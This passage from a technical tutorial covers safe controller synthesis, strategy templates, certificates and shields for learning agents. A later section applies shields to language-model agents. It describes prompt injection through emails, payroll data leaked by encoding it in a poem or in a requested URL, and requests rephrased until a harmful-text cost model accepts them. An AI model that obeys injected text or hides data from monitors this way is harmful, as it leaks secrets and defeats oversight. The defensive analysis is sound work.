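Phalakarn and colleagues use this fixed point for games with separate chance states. Their formula treats a chance state exactly like an opponent state, in that every possible successor must be in Y.

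### A complete list of safe choices

The unmarked actions determine exactly which policies are robustly safe. Any policy that uses only these actions is robustly safe from every state in W, even if it has memory or is randomised. Conversely, by the earlier argument about randomised policies, a robustly safe policy never gives positive probability to an action that could leave W.

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham introduced this idea into control theory in 1987. They called one controller more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows. A safety requirement has a single most permissive controller, and a designer can compute it before deciding what else the system should do.

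This usually fails for objectives that require progress. Suppose the robot must stay safe and also visit o1 at least once. It can hold for any finite number of steps and then go left. A list that allows all of these policies must allow holding at every step, so it also allows holding forever, which never reaches o1. Any limit on the number of holds excludes that policy, but also excludes some policies that work. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a proof that a most general winning strategy exists only for safety games.

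Researchers have tried several weaker notions. One is a policy that allows every behavior that any winning memoryless policy allows. Such a policy is possible for *parity* objectives, a broad class of progress objectives that assign each state a number and require the lowest number seen infinitely often to be even (some papers use the highest).

### Strategy templates

Another approach is to add rules about how often the controller takes an action. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck introduced such *strategy templates* for games without chance in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023). A template has three parts:

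| Part | Rule | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | never take them | right at s0 and brake at s1 |
| Co-live actions | take them only finitely often | left at s0, if the robot must eventually park for good |
| Live groups | if the play keeps returning to a state where the group has an action, keep taking actions from the group | left at s0, if the robot must visit o1 infinitely often |

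Pure safety requires only the first part, which forbids exactly the marked actions. For the objective "never collide, and visit o1 infinitely often", the robot may hold for any length of time, provided that it always eventually goes left again.

When a new requirement arrives, the designer can usually combine its template with the old one by taking all the rules from both. But if the site manager closes the wide aisle, the new template forbids going left while the old one requires it infinitely often, so the designer has to solve the game again.

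Unlike the list of safe actions, a template may miss some winning policies. Turning a template into a policy can also go wrong. The original method drops all forbidden and co-live actions and cycles through the rest. Phalakarn and colleagues, who extended templates to games with chance, wanted to keep the co-live actions available. Their policy chooses at random among the actions that aren't forbidden, and it multiplies a co-live action's weight by a factor below one each time it takes that action. They conclude that the policy takes a co-live action infinitely often with probability zero.

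That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the robot must eventually park for good, and the factor is ½. Its probability of going left is ½ at first, ⅓ after one departure and ⅕ after two, but it doesn't change between departures. The robot therefore repeats the same choice with a fixed positive chance of leaving, and eventually leaves with probability one. This is true after every departure, so with probability one the robot never parks for good.

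*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that prevents this. The probabilities of taking co-live actions must have a finite sum over the whole play. Halving the weight of "left" at every visit to the bay, rather than at every departure, would satisfy this condition. If the play keeps reaching states where a live group can be used, the probabilities of taking that group's actions must have an infinite sum.

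### Certificates for many policies at once

Baier and colleagues combine templates with *certificates*, which let someone check a safety guarantee without solving the game again. Let I be the set of states in which the play should remain, and let λ be the required probability of remaining there. A certificate gives each state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1 such that:

- x is at most 1 − λ at the start.
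- x is 1 at every state outside I.
- At an opponent state in I, no action makes the expected next value of x larger than its current value.

A controller policy *follows* the certificate if its choices in I never increase the expected value of x. Every such policy keeps the system in I with probability at least λ against every opponent. The probability of ever leaving I from s is at most x(s).

In one example, a robot can take a safe path to a factory or a risky one on which it gets stuck half the time. It must avoid getting stuck with probability at least 0.75. The certificate assigns 0 to the factory, 1 to being stuck and 0.25 to the fork. If the robot takes the risky path with probability p, the expected next value is p/2. This must not exceed the fork's value of 0.25, so the robot may choose any p up to 0.5.

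For almost-sure safety, λ is 1, so x must be 0 at the start. A state with x = 0 can lead only to other states with x = 0, since any positive value would raise the expectation above 0. The states with x = 0 that the policy can reach form an inductive invariant, the same kind of proof that the graph search produces. For the warehouse, x can be 0 on W, 0.1 at o2 and s2, and 1 at b. With these values, the robot can't brake at s1, because the expected next value would be 0.01 when it must be 0.

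A certificate can't guarantee progress, so the full method adds a template for the rest of the objective. It starts from a single winning policy and generalises it to many. On six case studies with 257 to 34,645 states, this took from a few seconds to about a minute, excluding the time to find the initial policy. If the initial policy is optimal from every state, the method can produce a certificate and template that only optimal policies follow. At least one optimal policy follows them, but other optimal policies may not.

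### The cost of starting from a formula

The linear running time holds when the computer already has a list of all states, but a designer who starts from a temporal formula usually has no such list. The formula refers to yes-or-no variables, some set by the controller and some by the environment, and n variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values. The formula is *realisable* if some controller satisfies it against every sequence of environment choices. Finding such a controller is called *reactive synthesis*.

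Realisability is a stronger condition than the existence of an acceptable play. Suppose a warning light must be on exactly when the forklift will pull out at the next step. Many plays satisfy this rule, but no controller can guarantee it, because the controller would have to predict the driver's next move.

The cost depends on which formulas the designer may use:

| Input | Cost of deciding whether a safe or correct controller exists |
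|---|---|
| Explicit game and bad set | linear time |
| Formula whose only temporal operator is "next" | PSPACE-complete |
| "Always ψ", with only "next" inside ψ | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any LTL formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, EXPTIME those solvable in exponential time, and 2EXPTIME those solvable in doubly exponential time. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. Arteche and Hermo (2021) prove the two middle rows in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved the last in 1989. A simple safety rule such as "after an alarm, don't enter the vault at the next step" belongs to a family of rules for which the problem takes exponential time in the worst case. For general LTL, the deterministic automaton can add a second exponential.

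Many designers use a restricted form called GR(1), in which a list of assumptions about the environment implies a list of guarantees by the system. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (Svoreňová, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) describes its complexity as cubic in the size of the formula, whereas Arteche and Hermo describe it as exponential in the size of the specification. The exponential figure is correct for a formula over n variables. The cubic bound applies to the size of the explicit game, which can be exponential in n.

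Synthesis tools usually don't model chance. For a safety formula, the designer can instead let the environment choose the random outcomes. This doesn't change the answer, because almost-sure safety depends only on which outcomes are possible.

Despite the worst-case bounds, current tools solve most of the standard test problems. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) compared four programs on 1,585 LTL problems from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, allowing 30 minutes for each problem.

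| Program | Decided realisability | Produced a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

These totals make the problems look easier than they are, because all four programs solved 924 of them in under ten seconds. None solved another 128 within the limit, so only the remaining few hundred are useful for comparing the programs. SemML's main technique is to add states to the automaton only as needed, repeatedly testing whether the part built so far is enough to decide the game. It uses a machine-learning model to guide where it looks next. Poor guidance slows the search but can't make the answer wrong.

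Language models can now do better on the same collection if a model checker verifies their answers. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes either a circuit or an environment policy that shows that no circuit can meet the specification. If the checker finds a violation, the model tries again with the counterexample. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two corrections, while ltlsynt won the competition with 1,297. The language models and the competition programs had different computation limits, so these figures don't show which approach is more efficient. A language model's failed attempt doesn't show whether a controller exists, whereas the classical algorithms always find the answer given enough time and memory.

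### If the start is outside the winning region

Sometimes the algorithm shows that no safe policy exists from the starting state. Suppose the warehouse robot has to begin at o2, perhaps because the charging point is in the narrow aisle.

The designer can change the building or the robot, or assume that the opponent won't make certain moves. To find these moves, Chatterjee and colleagues, in their work on environment assumptions, compute the states from which both players could achieve the objective by cooperating, then forbid every opponent move that leaves this set. Their games have no random moves, but the method also works for the warehouse if the objective must hold under every possible random outcome. By cooperating, the robot and the driver can guarantee that they avoid a collision from s0, o1, s1 and o2, but not from s2, where the brake may fail. The only driver move that leaves these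 four states is the push at o2, so the assumption is "the driver never pushes in the narrow aisle".

Forbidding as few moves as possible can give a worse result than forbidding more. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, a circuit must turn its output on one step after its input is on, but may never keep the output on for two steps in a row. It cannot do both if the input is on for two consecutive steps. Forbidding either of two moves would make the specification achievable, but one of these choices permits only a circuit whose output is always off. Their method forbids both moves. The resulting assumption excludes no play that would have been safe without it, and it is the smallest such assumption that makes the safety requirement achievable.

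The new specification requires safety only if the assumption holds. Once the driver breaks the assumption by pushing at o2, safety is no longer guaranteed, and even a deliberate collision satisfies the specification.

How much this costs in practice depends on how the robot uses the assumption. With the push at o2 forbidden, o2 belongs to the winning region, and "right" becomes a permitted action at the bay. Consider two robots that start at o2 and meet a driver who always pushes:

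- One keeps using the narrow aisle. It brakes there again and again, and it eventually collides with probability one.
- The other returns to the original list of safe actions as soon as it reaches the bay. It relies on the assumption only once, so its total risk is 0.1.

Both robots satisfy the new specification. A designer who needs an assumption to get the robot out of the narrow aisle should therefore not let the robot rely on that assumption to go back in.

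### If the safe policy does nothing

A robot that holds in the bay forever is safe but delivers nothing. The algorithm treats it the same as a robot that makes deliveries safely, because the objective only rules out collisions.

Synthesis programs can exploit such gaps. A machine that deadlocks has no infinite plays, so it trivially satisfies any formula that must hold on all of them. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) includes a check to stop language models from passing its tests in this way. An environment assumption can create a similar gap if the controller can make it false. Suppose an output must stay on until an input arrives, and the assumption is "the output will be on at some point". The controller can leave the output off forever, which makes the assumption false and so satisfies the specification. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore accept only assumptions that the environment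 can satisfy whatever the controller does.

The designer can remedy this by adding a goal. The designer first removes the actions that could leave W, then solves for the goal in the smaller game. This loses no solutions, because any policy that achieves the goal and is robustly safe must stay in W. If the goal is to visit o1 infinitely often, the robot must keep going left.

Finishing errands is harder to guarantee, because a driver who always pushes in the wide aisle can send the robot back to the bay every time. The designer could assume that a driver who meets the robot infinitely often gives way infinitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a *strongly fair* assumption and show that finding the smallest set of such assumptions is NP-hard in general. This assumption is much less dangerous than the one about the narrow aisle. If it is false, the robot retreats forever and finishes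 no more errands, but it never collides, because its safety doesn't depend on the driver giving way.

The designer can add a reward instead of a goal and choose the permitted policy that earns the most. The chosen policy then never takes an unsafe action, however large the reward for it. The reward can still favour inaction. For example, if each errand adds one point and each trip subtracts two, the best safe policy is to hold.

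Baier and colleagues tested this kind of choice with a simulated robot that shares a grid with a human. The robot had to avoid puddles and then keep maintaining a machine for as long as the human kept using it, with a success probability of about 0.86. At every step, the simulation assigned each action a random amount of mechanical wear, and the robot chose the permitted mixture of actions with the least wear. Over 2,000 runs of 1,000 steps, this reduced total wear by about 40% compared with the robot's fixed starting policy, with the same guaranteed probability of success. Some improvement was to be expected, because the fixed policy ignored the wear readings. The robot needed no new synthesis, because the certificate and the template already defined the acceptable choices.

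## Enforcing the safe choices on learned agents

An agent that learns by trial and error may try forbidden actions, especially early in training, when many of its choices are close to random. A *shield* is a program between the agent and its environment that lets only permitted actions through. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields for learning agents, adapting a 2015 idea for enforcing safety properties on other systems.

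### How a shield works

Alshiekh and colleagues build and run a shield in four steps:

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, like the one for the alarm rule.
2. Write a second automaton, the *abstraction*, that describes the environment. It reads the agent's actions and what the shield can observe, and it must accept every sequence that the real environment can produce.
3. Combine the two automata into a game in which the opponent picks the next observation and the controller picks the next action. Solve the game backwards from the bad set to find the winning region W and the permitted actions.
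4. While the agent runs, keep track of the current game state. If the agent proposes a permitted action, pass it on. Otherwise, execute a permitted action instead.

In the warehouse, the shield lets the agent hold or go left at s0. If the agent proposes going right, the shield substitutes one of those two actions. At s1, it makes the agent retreat if the agent proposes braking.

The abstraction can omit anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the parcel the robot is carrying. But if it omits too much, the shield becomes needlessly strict. Suppose it merges s1 and s2 into a single "blocked" state. This state doesn't record whether the robot has room to retreat, so the shield can rely only on braking, which may fail. Both crossings then count as unsafe, and the shield allows the robot only to hold.

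A shield also has to act well before any violation. In one example by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. The agent must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds, and in the automaton, a level below 1 litre or above 99 litres is a violation.

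Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds in which the tank can gain 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unspecified way. The agent has to learn this relationship, but the shield does not need it, and the combined game has only 602 states.

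### The guarantee and its conditions

Suppose that:

- the play starts in W;
- the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do, and the shield always knows the current game state;
- every action reaches the environment through the shield.

Then no play enters the bad set, whatever the agent proposes and whatever the opponent does.

The agent and the shield together form one controller policy that uses only permitted actions, and the previous section showed that every such policy is robustly safe from W.

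This argument doesn't depend on the agent's training, reward or neural network, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training. It would hold even if the opponent chose the agent's proposals.

The second condition matters because, in the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins the game as soon as the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. From then on, the shield permits every action and no longer protects anything. Because the shield tracks the abstraction, it can detect this moment, and a designer could program it to sound an alarm or stop the robot.

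Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it must. For every blocked action, some environment that fits the abstraction would make a violation possible after that action, whatever the agent did next. This environment picks its next state at random from all those the abstraction allows, much like the driver σ* in the earlier proof. The real environment may be less hostile, and then the shield blocks some actions that would have been harmless.

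### Learning with a shield

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind a *pre-shield*. It gives the agent a list of permitted actions, which suits learning algorithms that accept such lists. A *post-shield* corrects the agent's choice, so it works with almost any algorithm but complicates learning. For example, if the agent proposes braking but the shield makes it retreat, the algorithm must assign any reward that follows to one of the two actions.

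For cases where the shield replaces the agent's proposed action, Alshiekh and colleagues tried both punishing the proposed action and crediting it with the reward that followed. With either method, the final policy may still propose forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first permitted one.

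They tested shields on five tasks:

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with walls | under 2 seconds | the shielded agent tended to learn faster, and only unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle | under 2 seconds | one version of the shield led to the best route |
| Car driving round a block | 2 seconds | the shielded car never crashed, and the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
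| Water tank | under 1 second | all agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |
| Maze with a ghost, as in Pac-Man | under 7 seconds | the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

On the larger grid, the agent found the best route only when it ranked three actions and was not punished for the forbidden ones. When it proposed only one action or was punished, it settled on a worse route. Every run with a shield was safe, so how the shield treats rewards affects performance but not safety.

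A shield also preserves a learning algorithm's convergence guarantees if the agent can see the shield's state and the shield's rule for replacing actions never changes. The environment and the shield then form an MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP converges on this one.

Koenighofer and colleagues report a similar benefit when the other party is hostile. A drone had to deliver a package, and they modeled a second drone as trying to hit it. Without a shield, the agent learned to avoid collisions only after having many of them. With a shield, it had none and learned much faster because it did not have to learn how to avoid the other drone.

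They also note that shielding can slow learning, since an agent may learn something useful from states the shield blocks. An agent can therefore earn more reward under a shield that tolerates a small risk than under a strict one. The largest practical obstacle is the model. The most scalable methods handle billions of states, which may still be too few for many real systems. If a camera fails to detect the forklift, the shield looks up the wrong state and may allow a dangerous action.

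### Looking a few steps ahead

If the model is too large to solve, a program can search forward from the current state instead. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) does this for Atari games, using the game emulator as the model.

They first checked seven trained agents against 43 safety properties from about 30 games. The properties ranged from not losing a life to not letting a gun overheat. Each agent played each game from 30 starting states, which differed in how long the agent waited before its first move. After that, the game and the agent were both deterministic, so the 30 runs covered every possible play under these conditions.

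Twenty-four of the properties failed for every agent, and only four held for all of them. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 passed. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but no agent satisfied even half of the properties. All the agents overheated the gun in the game Assault, although an agent can prevent this by holding fire at the last moment. The training methods date from 2018 or earlier, so these counts don't measure current agents.

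Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield that simulates the next few steps before each move. The simulation first follows the agent's policy. If this leads to a violation, the shield backtracks to look for another sequence of actions that stays safe up to the search limit. If it finds none, it lets the agent act without restriction.

With a limit of five steps, both shielded agents satisfied all the *shallow* properties, which are those an agent can always avoid violating by acting differently in the last ten frames before the violation. But one agent still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and the other violated 21. Some violations happen long after the action that caused them. In the bowling game, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw.

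The layers of the backward algorithm explain this limit. A five-step search classifies a state as lost only if the agent can't avoid the bad set for five more steps. A state from which failure is certain in 50 steps still looks safe, and by the time the search detects the danger, no safe action is left. Searching further ahead quickly takes much more computation. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so there are up to about 1.9 million sequences of five actions and 3.6 trillion of ten, although the program usually finds a safe one early.

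The search also had no opponent to consider. Against the forklift driver, it would have to find an action that works for every reply.

### Shields for objectives that change

A standard shield enforces one fixed rule. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built shields that accept new rules while the agent is running and can also enforce progress. Their shields use the strategy templates from the previous section, which list forbidden actions, co-live actions that the agent may take only finitely often, and live groups that it must keep using.

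Suppose the agent's own policy takes action a with probability μ(a). At every step, the shield computes a new weight:

| Type of action | New weight |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | 0 |
| Co-live | μ(a) − γ × (number of times the agent has taken a) |
| In a live group | μ(a) + γ × (number of visits since the agent last used the group) |
| Any other | μ(a) |

The number γ controls how strongly the shield favors progress. The shield sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest into probabilities. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold θ and rescales again.

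In the warehouse, suppose the agent holds with probability 0.9, goes left with probability 0.08 and goes right with probability 0.02. It must visit o1 infinitely often, so "left" forms a live group. Let γ be 0.1 and θ be 0.05. The shield never lets the agent go right. After c visits to the bay without going left, the probability of going left is

(0.08 + 0.1c) / (0.98 + 0.1c).

This is about 0.08 at first and 0.55 after ten such visits. After 171 visits, the probability of holding falls below θ, and the robot has to go left. The safety part of the rule applies in full from the start for any value of γ.

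Under the policy of Phalakarn and colleagues, the robot never parks for good. The formula for co-live actions also avoids this problem. If the agent goes left with probability ½ and γ is 0.1, the weight of "left" reaches zero after five departures, and the robot then stays in the bay.

If the agent's policy gives probability one to a forbidden action, all the weights are zero and the shield cannot select an action. Anand and colleagues therefore first add a tiny probability to every action.

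When someone adds a rule, the shield combines the new rule's template with the existing one. This works only if the current state is in the winning region for all the rules together. Suppose a manager adds a rule that the robot must never again be blocked in the wide aisle, which makes s1 a bad state. If the robot is in the bay at that moment, it can hold and satisfy the new rule, but if it is at o1, the driver can push and no shield can prevent the violation.

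Anand and colleagues tested their shields on 383 random grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide, for 100,000 steps each. The agent had learned to collect rewards, and the shield had to make it also visit a target region again and again. The comparison method made the agent's policy more random, so that it reached the target by accident. For a similar average reward, the shielded agent visited the target far more often. Increasing γ led to more visits and less reward, especially when the target was far from the rewards.

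The team couldn't obtain the closest competing programs, so the experiments don't show whether this shield is better than others. They also tested the shield on a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely, though not necessarily on the landing pad. A safety shield can prevent crashes but can't make the lander reach the pad, so landing on the pad requires the progress part of the template.

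### Recovery when the model is unknown

All the shields above start with a list of possible transitions or with a simulator. Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG can learn from experience instead, but it guarantees only that the agent is safe with probability at least 1 − ε for some positive ε.

RECREG trains two policies. The *task policy* is trained to earn reward, and the *backup policy* is trained only to avoid violations. Before executing an action from the task policy, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent took this action and the backup policy chose every action after it. If the probability is below a limit εₜ for step t, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

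The limit doesn't depend on the task policy's later actions, so the method, like an ordinary shield, works for any task policy. If the shield allowed only zero risk and the backup policy were as safe as possible, the test would permit the same actions as the backward algorithm.

The first of the three versions is given all the transition probabilities, so it can apply the test correctly from the start. The second estimates the probabilities from counts, and the third learns the risk of each action directly. In these two versions, early estimates may be wrong, so the agent can break the rule during training. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, under their assumptions, training will with probability one produce a policy whose probability of breaking the rule is at most the risk limit ε.

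Their safety theorem requires the limits εₜ to add up to at most ε and the backup policy's risk at the start to be below ε. The proof overlooks the risk that the backup policy takes before the shield first accepts an action from the task policy. Take an episode of two steps with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 0.05 for each step:

1. At the first step, every action has a risk of at least 0.09. The shield rejects the task policy's action, and the backup policy takes the one with a risk of 0.09.
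2. At the second step, the backup policy would be perfectly safe. The task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.04, which the shield accepts.

The total risk is 1 − 0.91 × 0.96, or about 0.126, which exceeds 0.1 even though every condition of the theorem holds. A correct bound adds the backup policy's starting risk to the sum of the limits, so the error disappears if that risk is zero.

In the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli compared the first version with ProbShield, an earlier method that also knows the transition probabilities.

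| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: reward | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.933 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward on every task. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety on one task, by an amount that could be sampling error.

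Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with a learned simulator for the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than two other safe-learning methods and kept violations low. But it allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps. The limits can therefore add up to 270, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the total risk. They acknowledge that choosing the limits freely gives up the formal guarantee.

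### Shields for language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes a *tool call*, such as a request to open a file or send an email, an ordinary program executes it, and the model reads the result before writing the next call. Some results contain text from strangers. An email might include an instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address, and the model might follow it. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*.

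A shield for such an agent fits the same kind of game:

| Part of the game | Example for an email assistant |
|---|---|
| State | the record of all tool calls so far and of the data that reached the model |
| Bad set | every record in which payroll data has left the company |
| Opponent | whoever writes the untrusted text, together with the model |
| Controller | a program that executes or refuses each tool call |

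The model counts as part of the opponent, even though the company wants it to help, because nobody can list all the texts that would make it misbehave. A model that samples its words at random may also give some probability to almost any call. A guarantee with probability one must therefore cover every call the model might write, and a guarantee that does so holds for any injected text and any model.

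Suppose the assistant must not email outside addresses once it has opened the payroll file. Refusing a call can't break this rule, so the shield can always stay safe by refusing. W therefore contains every record that doesn't already break the rule, and the shield only has to check the next call.

The shield must look more than one call ahead if something can happen later that it can't refuse. Suppose the assistant can set up automatic forwarding to an outside address. Setting it up sends no payroll data, so a check that looks only one call ahead would allow it. But if the payroll office later emails a payslip, the mail server forwards it and the shield can't block it. The backward algorithm catches this because the opponent can reach the bad set from any record in which forwarding is active. The shield must therefore refuse the call that sets up forwarding.

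Several recent systems enforce rules on tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call against a formal specification while the model is generating it. In one example, the model writes a call that requires an earlier call to an authentication tool, and Agent-C finds that this earlier call is missing. With the weak until operator, this rule is

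¬protected W auth,

where "protected" labels the calls that need authentication. A two-state record is enough to enforce it. The paper argues that other monitors can't express conditions on the data that tools read or change, such as whether an account belongs to the person who is logged in.

In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response. For example, if the agent starts a financial transaction above a set amount, the system may ask the user to confirm it. The paper applies such rules to agents that write code, control robots in simulated homes, or drive cars. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) continues the work on temporal rules.

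Rules of this kind give a guarantee only if their details are right. If a rule only limits each payment to €1,000, injected text can still make the agent send fifty payments of €999. To prevent this, the shield has to record the total paid, much as the method of Sootla and colleagues keeps track of a budget.

Safety also depends on how the enforcer responds to an unsafe call. AgentSpec can also make the agent re-examine its own behaviour, which may catch many mistakes but can't guarantee safety against all injected text, because the text that misled the model may also mislead its self-examination. User confirmation is stronger, but only if the user notices what is wrong with the request. Refusing the call is the only one of these responses that works whatever the model and the user do.

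### Tracking where data goes

Enforcing rules about secrets requires a record of where data has gone. A program can label each file and pass the label on to everything made from that file. This is difficult with a language model. After reading a payroll file, the model can repeat a salary in any wording, or encode it in the first letters of a poem, which a program that searches outgoing emails for known salaries will miss.

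To give a guarantee, the shield has to assume that anything the model writes after reading the file may contain payroll data. This replaces a hard question about information with a simple rule about sequences of calls. But it also blocks harmless messages, so the assistant can no longer email a customer the shop's opening hours after reading the payroll file. A designer can reduce this problem by handling each task in a separate session, so that the model that writes to customers never sees the file.

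Another design fixes the sequence of tool calls before the model reads any untrusted text. Injected text then cannot add a call, but it may still change the contents of one. If the plan is to find a supplier's address in an email and send the order there, an attacker can supply a false address. The shield still needs a rule about which sources may provide an address.

These designs protect the secret, but they don't guarantee that the assistant finishes its task. An attacker can always fill an email with instructions that make the model propose forbidden calls, which the shield refuses until the assistant gives up. The safety theorem still holds in this case, just as it holds for a robot that never leaves the bay.

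The guarantee also covers only the channels that the shield controls. A designer may treat fetching a web page as harmless reading, but the agent can leak a salary to the website's owner by putting it in the address it requests. In 2026, agents acted through channels that their restrictions did not cover. The gap there was in the model of the system, not in the theorem.

### When a learned model decides what is harmful

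Tool calls leave an exact record, but whether text is harmful is a matter of judgement. Developers can train a second model, a *cost model*, to score how harmful a text is. They can then set a budget for the total score, as Sootla and colleagues do for other safety costs. A system that never exceeds the budget could be described as generating "almost surely safe" text.

The phrase then means only that the cost model's total score stays within the budget with probability one. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests would lead to harmful answers and the cost model misses 2% of those. The guarantee still holds even though the system gives 200 harmful answers.

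Such a guarantee is also easy to obtain. A program can score each finished answer and replace it with a fixed refusal if the score exceeds the budget. If the refusal itself scores as harmless, no returned answer exceeds the budget. More elaborate methods are therefore justified only if they give more useful answers for the same budget.

Searching for useful answers can make the cost model's errors more common. If the program generates a hundred candidates and picks the most useful one that the cost model accepts, it may favour harmful answers that the cost model can't detect, because those can be useful to someone who asked for something harmful. People who want harmful answers can also rephrase their requests until the cost model accepts a harmful answer.

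The automaton for the payroll rule has no such errors, because the tool calls determine whether the assistant has opened the file and sent an email. With a cost model, even a perfect shield is only as reliable as the model's scores. Measuring that reliability is a statistical problem that the safety theorem doesn't cover.

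## When the controller cannot see everything

A shield's guarantee holds only while the shield receives the current state, which real sensors often cannot determine. A camera may not show which of two identical docks a robot has reached, or whether a forklift is waiting behind a shelf. In a game with *partial observation*, the controller receives an *observation* at every step instead of the state, and several states can produce the same observation. The controller's policy can use only its past observations and actions, so it must act the same way after any two histories in which these are the same.

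The opponent may still see everything. Hiding the state from the opponent too would not make any unsafe policy safe, because the random opponent from the earlier proof needs no information.

### Tracking the possible states

The controller can keep a list of the states it might be in. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, call this set the controller's *knowledge*, K. When the controller takes action a and then observes o, it updates the set to

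K′ = Post(K, a) ∩ {states that produce o},

where Post(K, a) contains every state that can follow a state in K after action a, whatever the opponent and chance do.

A robot on a platform has three possible states: x (at the west dock), y (at the east dock) and b (fallen off the edge). Driving east from x leads to y, and driving west from y leads to x. Driving west from x or east from y leads to b. The docks look identical to the robot, but it can tell when it has fallen.

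If the robot could see which dock it was at, it would have a safe action at each. If it knows only that it is at one of the two, K is {x, y}. Driving east could lead to y or b, and driving west to x or b. No action is safe from both states, so the robot has no safe policy.

A robot that knows it starts at x can stay safe by alternating between driving east and west forever, starting with east. Its knowledge alternates between {x} and {y}. This policy needs one bit of memory, because the robot makes the same observation at both docks. Without memory, a robot that always drives east falls on its second trip, and one that tosses a coin each time eventually falls with probability one. With full observation, the robot would never need memory to stay safe.

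The robot can also lose knowledge. Suppose it may wait, but while it waits, someone else may use a conveyor belt to carry it to the other dock. The possible results are:

| Knowledge | Drive east | Drive west | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x} | {y}: permitted | {b}: forbidden | {x, y}: permitted |
| {y} | {b}: forbidden | {x}: permitted | {x, y}: permitted |
| {x, y} | {y} or {b}: forbidden | {x} or {b}: forbidden | {x, y}: permitted |

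Waiting is always safe, but after waiting once the robot can never safely drive again.

The general method builds a new game whose states are the knowledge sets. The controller picks an action, and the opponent picks the next observation from the possible ones. A knowledge set is bad if it contains a bad state. The backward algorithm then finds the winning knowledge sets and the permitted actions, as it does for ordinary states.

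An action must be safe from every state in K because any of them could be the true state. Against an opponent who moves at random, each has positive probability, and the controller cannot tell them apart. An action that is unsafe from even one of them therefore leads to a violation with positive probability.

Knowledge can also include information that a single observation lacks. In the warehouse, suppose a blocked robot sees the same thing in either aisle. If it remembers that it went left, its knowledge is {s1}, and it can safely retreat.

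Sure and almost-sure safety remain equivalent. *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (2009) shows this for a single player facing only chance. If the player can stay safe with probability one from a knowledge set, a policy based on knowledge alone keeps it surely safe. Staying safe with positive probability is easier. On the platform without a conveyor belt, a robot that starts at an unknown dock can assume it is at x and begin alternating, and it never falls if the assumption is correct.

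### The cost of tracking sets

If n states look alike, there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty knowledge sets, which is about a million for 20 states and a trillion for 40. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) lists almost-sure safety as EXPTIME-complete for *partially observable MDPs* (POMDPs), compared with polynomial time for ordinary MDPs. Adding an opponent who makes their own moves doesn't change the complexity class, because replacing that opponent with a random one gives a POMDP with the same safe policies.

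The algorithm by Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues stores only the largest winning sets instead of listing every set. This is enough because a policy that is safe from every state in K is also safe from every state in any subset of K. The stored sets form an *antichain*, meaning that none of them contains another. In the dock game with waiting, the single set {x, y} represents all the winning sets. The algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case.

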